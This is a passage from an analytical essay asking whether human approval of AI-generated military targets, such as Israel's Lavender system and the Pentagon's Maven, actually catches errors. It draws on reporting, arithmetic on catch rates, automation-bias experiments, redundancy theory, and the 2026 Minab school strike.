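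A longer conversation would not necessarily have helped. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so officers often had no older file to compare with what they heard. And if nine in ten nominations are valid, a clue makes error as likely as not only if it is nine times as common among wrong targets as among valid ones. A woman's voice easily meets that threshold, but a man sounding puzzled or talking about his children's homework does not. An officer who refuses only when a mistake is more likely than not will therefore approve nearly every man. The law of war sets a lower threshold for refusal. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which Israel has not joined, requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt.

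### What rests on anonymous testimony

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives it may attack. The IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

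The figures in Abraham's article come from unnamed sources. Four sources gave the number of 37,000, and the 20-second figure is B.'s description of his own work. The Guardian published a parallel account, but +972 had shared its sources' testimony with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024), so the two reports do not corroborate each other. John Kirby, then a White House spokesman, said that the United States had not verified the story, according to Dawn.

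Three other sources support parts of the account, but none of them confirms the 20 seconds or the check on sex. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the colonel who headed the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He said that a machine had found Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021 by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, stressing that people take the final decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that no system tries to predict who is a militant. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. In a separate NZ Herald report based on interviews with more than a dozen people, soldiers and others say that automation made it easier to generate targets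 quickly, including low-level militants.

In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released a film about the war, "NAZA", named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. At least one interviewee says that Lavender had a 15 per cent error rate, that it linked 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members, and that a strike based on its analysis killed an elderly woman and her family. If Lavender had marked the woman herself, the check on sex should have saved her. But The Times of Israel's *NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* points out that the film gives no date, place or second source for the incident and seldom identifies the roles its speakers had.

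Fabian, in *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’*, quotes the IDF's response to the film, which said that AI "has never independently selected targets to strike". That would be literally true even of an army whose officers approved each name after 20 seconds. A military source gave a more specific account in JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*. He said intelligence work is the first of five stages, followed by operational planning, legal review, a commander's authorisation and a reassessment based on real-time information. He said the film's witnesses typically know only the beginning of the process.

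B. also describes a later check of the expected harm to civilians, so the dispute is mostly about whether anyone after B. checked again who the man was. The directives set out what analysts had to do and the witnesses describe what analysts did, so both may be accurate.

### The arithmetic of a partial check

As in the earlier comparison with an alternative system, *N* is the number of nominations and *e* the share of them that are wrong. With *s* for the catch rate, which that comparison called *c*,

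wrong strikes = *N* × *e* × (1 − *s*).

These numbers are illustrative and do not describe Lavender. A machine nominates 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. Thirty of those 100 are women, and all 900 valid targets are men. The officer refuses every woman and approves every man, which stops 30 wrong strikes and no valid ones. Of the remaining 970 strikes, 70 are wrong, so the share of wrong strikes falls from 10 per cent to about 7.2 per cent.

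This is a substantial gain, and small changes elsewhere can cancel it. Suppose that *N* × *e* grows by a factor *k* while the catch rate stays the same. Wrong strikes return to the level they would have had without the officer when

*k* × (1 − *s*) = 1, or *k* = 1 / (1 − *s*).

If the officer catches 30 per cent of wrong nominations, the break-even factor is about 1.43, meaning that the check prevents no net errors once wrong nominations rise by that factor. For example, if the force nominates 1,430 people instead of 1,000 and the error rate stays at 10 per cent, there are 143 wrong nominations, the officer stops 43, and 100 go ahead. The result is the same with 1,000 nominations and an error rate of 14.3 per cent. With 20 per cent more nominations and an error rate of 12 per cent, there are about 101 wrong strikes. The factor is 1.04 for a catch rate of 4 per cent, 2 for 50 per cent and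 10 for 90 per cent. Laboratory studies have measured catch rates for people reviewing faulty machine advice, but the 30 per cent here is only an assumption.

Abraham's sources have given two error rates for Lavender, 10 and 15 per cent. A reviewer who stops three mistakes in ten would lower the higher rate to 10.5 per cent, so the uncertainty about Lavender's error rate can be larger than the reviewer's whole benefit.

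The number of targets can change by even more. The Irish Examiner's *US-made AI empowers Israel’s warfare* quotes the Israeli military as saying that AI tools "make more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy". At constant accuracy, wrong strikes rise in proportion to the number of targets. Ben Daniel (2026) reports in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, more than twice as many as in all 51 days of the 2014 war and about three times the daily rate. To keep wrong strikes from increasing after a threefold rise in targets, a reviewer would have to stop two of every three wrong nominations.

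The comparison does not show that the approval step caused the rise. Ben Daniel describes pressure from the top, with Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asking two days into the war why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. The need for approval was apparently holding the number down then, which counts in its favour. Whether an approval step can itself encourage higher volume or more errors depends on how the people around it behave.

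The example so far assumes that the officer refuses no valid targets. Most real reviewers will refuse some, because they act on hunches or partial evidence. Suppose she also refuses 10 per cent of valid nominations. The table adds a better machine that is wrong 1 per cent of the time.

| Per 1,000 nominations | Machine wrong 10% of the time | Machine wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations | 100 | 10 |
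| Wrong strikes stopped (30%) | 30 | 3 |
| Wrong strikes that go ahead | 70 | 7 |
| Valid targets refused (10%) | 90 | 99 |
| Valid targets refused for each wrong strike stopped | 3 | 33 |

The break-even factor is 1.43 in both columns because the error rate cancels out of the formula. The number of wrong strikes the officer stops falls from 30 to 3, while the number of valid targets she refuses rises slightly. A commander who accepted losing three valid targets for each wrong strike stopped might well not accept losing 33. This calculation supports critics who say that improving machines will make the human check pointless.

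The calculation assumes, however, that the force strikes no more targets with the better machine than with the worse one. If it strikes ten times as many, there are again 100 wrong nominations and the officer again stops 30. Her catch rate may also fall. Developers who improve a machine's perception are likely to remove gross errors first, because those are the easiest to find and describe. If the 90 mistakes that disappear include all 30 that she would have caught at a glance, she would catch none of the remaining ten.

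Better perception would also have done little to reduce Lavender's errors. A camera that never confused a truck with a rocket launcher would not help establish who is carrying a phone, or whether a civil defence worker counts as a militant.

### Errors that machine and reviewer share

Even a careful, unhurried reviewer would miss shared-source errors, which the machine and the reviewer both make because they rely on the same faulty data. The strike on the school in Minab, which outdated data probably caused, is a likely example.

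An error can enter while intelligence staff are still assembling the evidence. The Israeli military uses Microsoft's Azure to transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages, an Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press (Fortune, 2025). Staff can then cross-check the results against the military's own targeting systems, and vice versa. If the translation software turns a harmless remark into an instruction to fighters, a targeting system that takes in the translation raises the speaker's score. An analyst who wants to confirm the score then opens the translation and finds the instruction. The file appears to hold two pieces of evidence, but both come from one mistranslated sentence. An Arabic speaker could find the error by listening to the recording, but even ten analysts reading only the English text could not.

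RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that a model such as Lavender is likely to reproduce the biases of those who built and tested it, and that it then narrows the intelligence that reaches later stages. RUSI also found no indication that anyone corrected the model during operational use, which would mean that the same faults kept reaching the same reviewers.

If a share *f* of the wrong nominations are shared-source errors, the catch rate cannot exceed 1 − *f* and the break-even factor cannot exceed 1/*f*. Suppose that 60 of 100 wrong nominations come from faulty data that the reviewer also uses. Even a perfect reviewer with unlimited time can stop at most 40, and if wrong nominations rise by two thirds, as many get through as with no check. Raising her catch rate above 40% takes a second source, such as an informant or live video of the house.

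The same reasoning applies to the IDF's defence that a strike passes through five stages. If each stage independently stopped 30 per cent of the wrong nominations that reached it, about 17 in 100 would get through all five. If every stage took the man's identity from the same database entry, the later four would catch no further identity errors, and 70 would get through. Planners and lawyers may still have a large effect on the choice of bomb or the number of neighbours put at risk. But catching a mistaken identity depends on someone at some stage looking at evidence that did not come from that entry. The military source told JNS that legal advisers review the intelligence as well as the plan, and that commanders may receive real-time information unknown to the analysts. If that information concerned who was in the house, the later stages could have caught identity errors that B. missed.

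### Petrov and the check that rarely matters

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet bunker near Moscow that monitored early-warning satellites. The computers reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds, not the flame of a missile. His intervention is the best-known case of a person refusing to believe a machine, and it is a natural argument for keeping a human check that rarely changes a decision.

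The argument has force when the rare error is also the worst one. Suppose that 99 of a machine's 100 wrong nominations would each kill five civilians, and that the last one, a crowded hospital, would kill 500. A reviewer who notices only the hospital catches 1 per cent of the errors but prevents 500 of 995 deaths. Her break-even factor is 1.01 counted in strikes and about 2 counted in deaths. A defender of cursory review should therefore ask for catch rates weighted by the harm of each error, and critics who cite only the share of mistakes stopped may be understating the check's benefit.

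A cursory check helps only if the worst errors are also the obvious ones. A hospital is often easy to recognise, but a family home with the wrong man's phone in it looks like every other home on the list, and the strike kills everyone inside. According to the sources on Lavender, many of the deadly mistakes looked ordinary.

Petrov's check was a real one, though it may have looked like a formality until that night. He expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and Soviet ground radars, a separate source of evidence, did not confirm the launch. He was an engineer by training and knew that the satellite system was new and not fully reliable. If the missiles had been real, the radars would have picked them up within minutes, and he would presumably have changed his report. We can't estimate from one night how often he would have believed true and false alarms,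 and he later told interviewers that he had been far from certain, but his answer depended on the facts in a way that B.'s approval of a male voice did not.

An alarm was also a rare and frightening event for Petrov. An officer who handles dozens of nominations a day, nine in ten of them good, has little reason to treat any one of them as Petrov treated the five missiles in the warning. Petrov thought that colleagues with a purely military training might have passed the warning on. If so, the check might have been nominal with another officer in his post. He also did not have the last word. He reported to commanders who would have had to decide on any launch, and it is uncertain what they would have done with a different report.

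Like an officer reviewing strikes on homes in Gaza, he risked little by doubting the computer. If he was wrong, the radars would soon have shown it, whereas believing a false alarm could have led to nuclear war. A junior militant asleep at home will probably be there again the next night, so an officer who doubts the identification can wait a day and look for another source. An officer who refuses to strike a launcher that is about to fire takes a much larger risk, and in that case losing 33 valid targets for each wrong strike stopped would matter a great deal.

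## Experiments on whether reviewers correct a wrong machine

Psychologists and political scientists have measured something close to the catch rate, which the earlier arithmetic assumed was 30 per cent. They gave people a task, showed them the answer of a machine that is often wrong, and counted how often people accepted it. None of these experiments involved real strikes, and some resemble targeting much more than others.

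### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to play a drone operator. Participants saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to identify the missing symbol. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot introduced itself as fallible, but participants did not know that it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

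In the laboratory version, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the cases in which the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent. In an online version with 423 people, they reversed it in 67.3 per cent of such cases, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. When the robot agreed, hardly anyone changed their answer. Whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen made no difference. People reversed 65.1 per cent of the time even when the machine had no humanlike manner and its responses appeared in a text box.

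These results compare people who have a bad adviser with people who have none, whereas the critics compare a machine that has a reviewer with the same machine without one. The results can also be used for the critics' comparison, assuming that people's first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot went on to disagree. In every 1,000 disagreements in the laboratory, people were right 721 times at first and 538 times after 583 reversals, so they must have given up 383 right answers and corrected 200 wrong ones. The robot was wrong in the 721 cases where the person had first been right, and people kept their answers in 338 of them. In 1,000 agreements, the robot would be wrong another 279 times, whenever the person was, and people almost never noticed. Altogether, people rejected about 34 per cent of the robot's wrong answers.

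The same calculation for the online version gives about 20 per cent. That figure is less reliable because it implies that people who had been right gave way more often than people who had been wrong, whereas Holbrook and colleagues found the opposite.

A robot that answers at random is right half the time. When people made the final identification, about 63 per cent of answers were right in the laboratory and about 53 per cent online. The robot made its reviewers less accurate than they would have been alone, which is a good reason not to use it. But they were still more accurate than the robot, though only barely online.

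Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures. It tested memory, and when the image reappeared, it contained nothing participants could check. An officer who receives only a name and a score is in a similar position, unlike one with live video. Participants in the online version also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves and received no feedback on either's performance, so following it was reasonable given what they believed.

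Two other features probably raised the catch rate above what a targeting officer would achieve. Participants formed their own opinion before they heard the robot's, whereas the officers who checked Lavender's list started with the machine's nomination. Participants who initially judged a target to be a civilian were also less willing to change their minds than those who initially judged it to be an enemy. An officer with the same reluctance is more likely to stop a wrong nomination, though fear of letting a fighter escape could make her less likely to do so.

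### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, a task that was easier to check. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, from an adviser described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They could keep or change their answer.

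Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of cases where they received advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that, with an AI adviser, the probability of changing was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. They conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. People also changed their answers more often when the task was harder, and less often if they had done well when practising.

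The experiment does not show how often people catch a machine's mistakes, because its main measure counts changes towards right advice and changes towards wrong advice alike. The participants were also bad at the task, averaging 2.65 correct out of five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5. People who can hardly tell a friendly aircraft from a hostile one will catch few of a machine's mistakes, whatever their attitude to machines.

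A group of 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task in May 2025. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the comparison group 52 per cent. In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to settle the answer, the cadets switched to the AI's advice in 8.3 per cent of cases when it was wrong, and the comparison group in 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for factors such as age, sex and practice scores.

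A participant who had already made the same mistake as the machine had nothing to switch and still ended up wrong, so these figures do not imply catch rates of 92 and 82 per cent. If first answers were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, the cadets rejected the AI's wrong answer in about 69 per cent of cases and the public in about 34 per cent. Both estimates are probably too high, because the practice rounds had no time limit and no hidden features. About 25 of the 35 percentage points between the two groups come from the cadets' greater skill at recognising aircraft, and the other 10 from their greater resistance to bad advice.

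Kahn and colleagues also report that both cadets and members of the public rejected correct advice in about 44 per cent of the scored trials, and conclude that people are more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. The 44 per cent figure probably overstates how often people reject correct advice. Each cadet completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions had an AI adviser, so there were about 524 trials with AI advice, and the researchers scored 516. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's own answer, so the cadet had nothing to change.

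The cadets were students taking a survey of about 12 minutes for a tiny course bonus, not officers on duty. Their result is still the most direct evidence that people with relevant training can catch a machine's errors when the evidence is on the screen. It does not show whether they could tell whose phone a man is carrying. The cadets also switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, 8.5 per cent of the time against 4.6, while the public made almost no distinction. Relying on that description is sensible if it is accurate, but a force that overstates how well it has tested its software would make its officers less likely to object.

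### When review makes the answers worse

Review lowers overall accuracy when reviewers overturn right answers more often than wrong ones. Strictly, this means they reject a larger share of the machine's right answers than of its wrong ones, so *d* is below zero and they do worse than a coin toss.

There is also a weaker sense that is much easier to meet. A good machine gives far more right answers than wrong ones, so a reviewer who rejects a smaller share of the right answers than of the wrong ones can still reject more right answers in total. The officer in the earlier table did this, but she could only refuse strikes. A crew that can replace the machine's verdict with its own can cause deaths that the machine would not have. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues cite it as a case in which the ship's Aegis combat system correctly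 identified a civilian airliner and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The broadest evidence on accuracy comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations, a small gap compared with the usual variation in performance. The combination did better than people alone where people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people.

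That study covered mostly older kinds of AI. An October update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better, the people alone or the AI alone. AI agents did the searching, reading and coding, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so errors may remain. Individual results also varied enormously, which limits how well the average predicts the result for any one task. But two largely separate bodies of experiments have now produced similar findings, so better AI is unlikely to solve the problem by itself.

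*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes oversight that detects errors from oversight that achieves "synergy", in which people and AI together outperform either alone. Synergy is a demanding standard for a force deciding whether to keep an approval step. Premise 1 concerns only whether reviewers detect errors, and a reviewer can stop wrong strikes while making the whole system less accurate. The meta-analyses therefore matter more for Davidovic's test, by which a person should stay only if the system works better with one, than for Premise 1.

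The 2026 update also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though it cautions that this is a correlation. In targeting, that would mean asking the officer something the machine has not answered, such as who else is in the house, instead of asking her to confirm its answer about the man.

### A wrong assistant and a time limit

In *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion article in the Stanford student newspaper, Gupta (2026) cites a recent experiment as a warning about targeting. He writes that people followed an AI assistant about three times in four when it was wrong, and that a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that they would follow it rather than override it. The experiment supports the first claim, but the second needs qualification.

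*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) reports experiments in which Shaw and Nave, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, gave 1,372 people seven reasoning puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Most participants could consult a chatbot, and did so about half the time. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short, confident explanation. Across the experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong adopted its answer 73.2 per cent of the time.

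In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People who could use it solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to give right answers and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones. Overall, they were more confident than people without it. Those who consulted it rejected its wrong answers more often than its right ones, at 20.2 per cent compared with 7.3 per cent.

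The second experiment imposed the time limit on about half of its 485 participants. When they consulted the chatbot, people under the limit followed its wrong answers 72.3 per cent of the time, against 74.6 per cent for people with unlimited time. They followed its right answers 67.4 per cent of the time, against 80.3 per cent. People under the limit therefore rejected about 33 per cent of the chatbot's right answers and 28 per cent of its wrong ones, which is a net negative effect in the strict sense. The difference may be due to chance, because the effect of the limit did not differ reliably between right and wrong answers. But it suggests that haste can make a check nearly nominal without making people more obedient, because they still reject answers but no longer reject wrong ones more often than right ones.

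Gupta's tripled odds come from a pooled analysis that compares following the chatbot when it was wrong with overriding it successfully. Under the limit, successful overrides fell by about 12 percentage points to 6.2 per cent, while cases in which people rejected the chatbot and still got the puzzle wrong rose by about 8 points to 13.8 per cent. An officer who must approve or refuse a strike does not need to find the right answer, because refusing a wrong nomination prevents the strike even if her reason is bad. The estimate is also very uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from almost no increase in the odds to a tenfold increase.

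The chatbot also made the mistakes that people tend to make themselves, which were harder to catch than random errors. Similarly, a targeting machine trained on analysts' past judgements may make mistakes that analysts find plausible. In other respects the puzzles are easier to review than a strike, because a participant with enough time could work out the answer alone, while an officer given a nomination without the supporting evidence often cannot.

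In a third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid half of the participants for each right answer and told them immediately whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, against 20.0 per cent in the comparison group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were checking more carefully and not just becoming suspicious. Motivation and feedback can therefore double the rate at which people catch a machine's errors. Armed forces can supply motivation, but quick feedback is harder to provide, because after a strike on a house, who was inside may not be known for weeks, or may never be known.

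Resistance to a machine's advice may also depend on the question. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in military ethical decisions, found that participants often doubted a robot's moral understanding. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None described following its advice blindly. These self-reports are weaker evidence than a count of rejected errors, because few people would say they follow advice blindly, and Holbrook's participants might have given similar accounts. Still, the finding fits the idea that people defer more readily to a machine about what is in a picture than about whether to kill the person in it.

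### When errors are rare

The machines in these experiments were wrong about half the time, far more often than the 10 or 15 per cent reported for Lavender. Reviewers may well catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by the health informatics researchers David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

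Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports a similar result from his own experiments. People given direct answers relied more on the system over time, and when it later gave wrong guidance, they were less able to detect even obvious errors. He gives no figures there. If the effect is large, it threatens the defenders' best argument, because even gross errors would get through.

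Some of this deference is rational. Suppose a reviewer is right 72 per cent of the time, a machine is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the machine will be right about 78 per cent of the time, or about 97 per cent if its overall accuracy is 99 per cent. A reviewer who wants only to be right as often as possible should always defer, and her catch rate would be zero. A reviewer who thinks killing a civilian is much worse than missing a fighter should still refuse a strike at 78 per cent, because approving it would mean accepting a 22 per cent chance of killing the wrong person. Telling officers to avoid wrongful deaths can therefore produce a very different catch rate from telling them to be accurate, even with the same officers and the same information.

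### Plausible catch rates

The table collects the rates at which people rejected a machine's answers. The figures marked "about" are estimates from the arithmetic above.

| Study and condition | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues, laboratory | about 34% | about 9% |
| Holbrook and colleagues, online | about 20% | about 15% |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 20% | 7% |
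| Shaw and Nave, 30-second limit | 28% | 33% |
| Shaw and Nave, pay and feedback | 42% | 8% |
| Kahn and colleagues, young public | about 34% | no comparable figure |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | about 69% | no comparable figure |

People without special training or incentives rejected between a fifth and a third of the wrong answers. At those rates, a 25 to 50 per cent rise in wrong nominations would cancel the benefit of the check. If the cadets' rate held in the field, it would take a threefold rise in wrong nominations to cancel the benefit.

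Targeting officers could do better than most of these participants, since they have training, more at stake and sometimes other sources to consult. They could also do worse, because they see the machine's answer first and its errors are rarer than in the experiments. Above all, they can catch an error only if the evidence on the screen can reveal it. If a third of wrong nominations look wrong on the screen, and reviewers catch between a third and two thirds of those, the overall catch rate is between 11 and 22 per cent. The share of wrong nominations that look wrong is a guess, and one third may be much too high for a list of men identified by their phones.

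Premise 1 is therefore plausible if "few" means a minority of wrong strikes. The experiments support the stronger claim, that a hurried reviewer stops almost none, only when the evidence gives her no basis for judging the strike. Gaube and colleagues write that the conditions for effective oversight "are yet to be understood".

None of these studies measured how often reviewers caught wrong nominations in combat. That would require knowing which of many nominations were wrong, including the ones reviewers refused. Armed forces often cannot establish who a strike killed, and they have little reason to investigate a man they decided not to attack. They could plant false nominations in an exercise, but the results would probably be secret. Kahn and colleagues describe their work with the cadets as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

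The conditions of review in combat are in dispute. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 Washington Post investigation, think the early reports that officers had only seconds to check Lavender's targets were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. Accident reports don't show how many errors crews caught on other days, because an error caught in time seldom leads to a public inquiry. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles in 2003, which killed three people after an automated system misidentified aircraft and crews followed a practice of relying on its automatic settings. In the Vincennes case, by contrast, the crew overruled a machine that was right.

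## Whether an approval step makes everyone else less careful

If a reviewer catches between 11 and 22 per cent of wrong nominations, which the experiments suggest is plausible, a rise of 12 to 28 per cent in wrong nominations would cancel the benefit. Premise 2 is that the approval step can itself cause such a rise, because the people around the reviewer take less care when they think someone else will check. No one appears to have published a measurement of this effect in a targeting chain. The best-known theory of how it might work comes from a debate about guarding nuclear power plants.

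### Why more guards can mean less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to post more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could increase the risks they were supposed to reduce.

The argument for more guards is based on redundancy, the engineering principle of adding back-ups in case one part fails. If each guard misses an intruder one time in ten, and the guards err independently, two guards will both miss him one time in a hundred. Sagan described three ways this reasoning can go wrong. A single fault can defeat several guards at once (common-mode error), each guard can do less because the others are there (social shirking), and people who feel safer can take bigger risks (overcompensation).

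Adding a guard can make a site less safe, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each guard has a 10 per cent chance of missing an intruder and a 2 per cent chance of secretly working for the thieves, and one traitor is enough to let them in. A single guard then fails 11.8 per cent of the time, two guards 4.9 per cent and three guards 6.0 per cent. The third guard increases the failure rate because the extra risk of treachery is larger than the remaining risk that two honest guards both miss the intruder.

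Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a generic security system with a growing guard force and found support for two of the three mechanisms, including common-mode error. That result depends on people behaving as the model assumes. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, added further risks, such as weakening guards' belief that they are valued members of a team, and cited interviews suggesting that some plants had seen such effects after 2001. But he pointed out, as Sagan acknowledged, that these arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought. More guards might still bring a substantial benefit.

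Sagan was writing about guards who could each stop an intruder. His warning is more relevant to targeting, because a nominal check stops so little that fairly small side effects could outweigh its benefit. How strongly it applies depends on how those side effects arise.

Common-mode error in targeting is mostly the shared-source error described earlier. It can cancel the benefit of an approval step, but it seldom makes the step harmful, since the officer can only refuse strikes. The design of the software may matter more. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief. On a single platform, corrections and mistakes can both reach everyone at once, and staff can no longer notice when two systems disagree.

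### How much harm shirking can do

In 1994 two US fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The lead pilot mistook them for Iraqi aircraft, and his wingman's job was to confirm this independently. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, recounts that the wingman couldn't get a clear view and said only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified the helicopters correctly.

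The wingman's confirmation was a nominal check, since he would have reported two helicopters whoever owned them. The case shows that people in a chain can mistake each other's silence for a judgement. It doesn't show that the lead pilot would have looked again if he had been alone, and premise 2 depends on that comparison.

An approval step could be worse than none if it leads analysts to shirk. Suppose analysts working without a later check weed out 40 of a machine's 100 wrong nominations, so that 60 become strikes. If an officer then reviews what they pass and catches 10 per cent of the wrong nominations, 54 wrong strikes go ahead, provided the analysts stay as careful as before. If they relax and weed out only 30, 70 reach her and 63 go ahead, which is worse than having no officer. The result is worse whenever the analysts weed out 33 or fewer, so they don't have to relax very much.

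Shirking alone can make a check worse than none only if the people who relax used to catch a larger share of errors than the check does. If the analysts had caught only 5 wrong nominations, adding the officer would still help even if they stopped looking altogether, because she would let through 90 instead of 95. The danger is therefore greatest where a force adds a formality to a process that already works well. According to Abraham's sources, no analyst in the Lavender process examined the raw intelligence before an officer listened for a man's voice, so there was little human care for the officer's check to reduce.

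The example also assumes that the officer catches the same 10 per cent whatever the analysts do. Relaxed analysts will probably let more obvious errors through, and she will catch a larger share of those. Some analysts may work harder because they know that somebody will read the file. The balance of these effects is an empirical question, and it could differ between a calm headquarters and one racing to finish a list.

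### Overconfidence and software that invites agreement

Overcompensation has no such limit, because a commander who feels protected by an approval step can keep adding targets, lower the threshold for nominating people or accept older intelligence. According to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, as summarised by GZERO Media (2026), Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before large language models were added and 5,000 afterwards. She says commanders still make the final call, but the ability to cross-check is eroding. If the share of wrong nominations stayed the same and reviewers caught 20 per cent of them, a force with five times as many nominations would make four times as many wrong strikes as a force working at the old pace with no reviewers.

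The effect Manson describes comes mainly from faster software. To blame the approval step, a critic would have to show that commanders would have accepted fewer targets if nobody had been approving them. Political leaders in both the Israeli and American campaigns wanted a great many strikes quickly, and that explains the volume without assuming that the approval step gave anyone a false sense of security.

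Davidovic makes the related point that developers can adjust an interface during trials until operators agree with the machine, even if they have no wish to deceive. In a hypothetical trial of 100 nominations, 95 are right. With a display that leads with the raw evidence, operators approve 85 of the right ones and 1 of the 5 wrong ones. With a display that leads with a confidence score, they approve 94 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones. Agreement with the machine rises from 86 to 98 per cent, and the number of correct decisions rises from 89 to 95.

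Most developers would choose the new display, which improves overall accuracy. But operators now stop one wrong nomination instead of four, and *d*, the difference between the shares of valid and invalid targets they approve, falls from 0.69 to 0.19. Their approval has become more nominal. A commander might also read the trial's 98 per cent agreement as evidence that human experts had endorsed the machine. Reporting the catch rate separately from overall accuracy would expose the problem. It is unclear how often developers tune targeting software in this way, since armed forces and their suppliers seldom publish such trials.

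### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 teachers.

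The Pentagon began a full inquiry in March. Officials involved in it, who asked not to be named, described its findings to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times ran Bloomberg's investigation as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* relays a separate CNN account, based on CNN's own unnamed sources.

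The school stands on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, but US databases still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and logged remarks about them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting.

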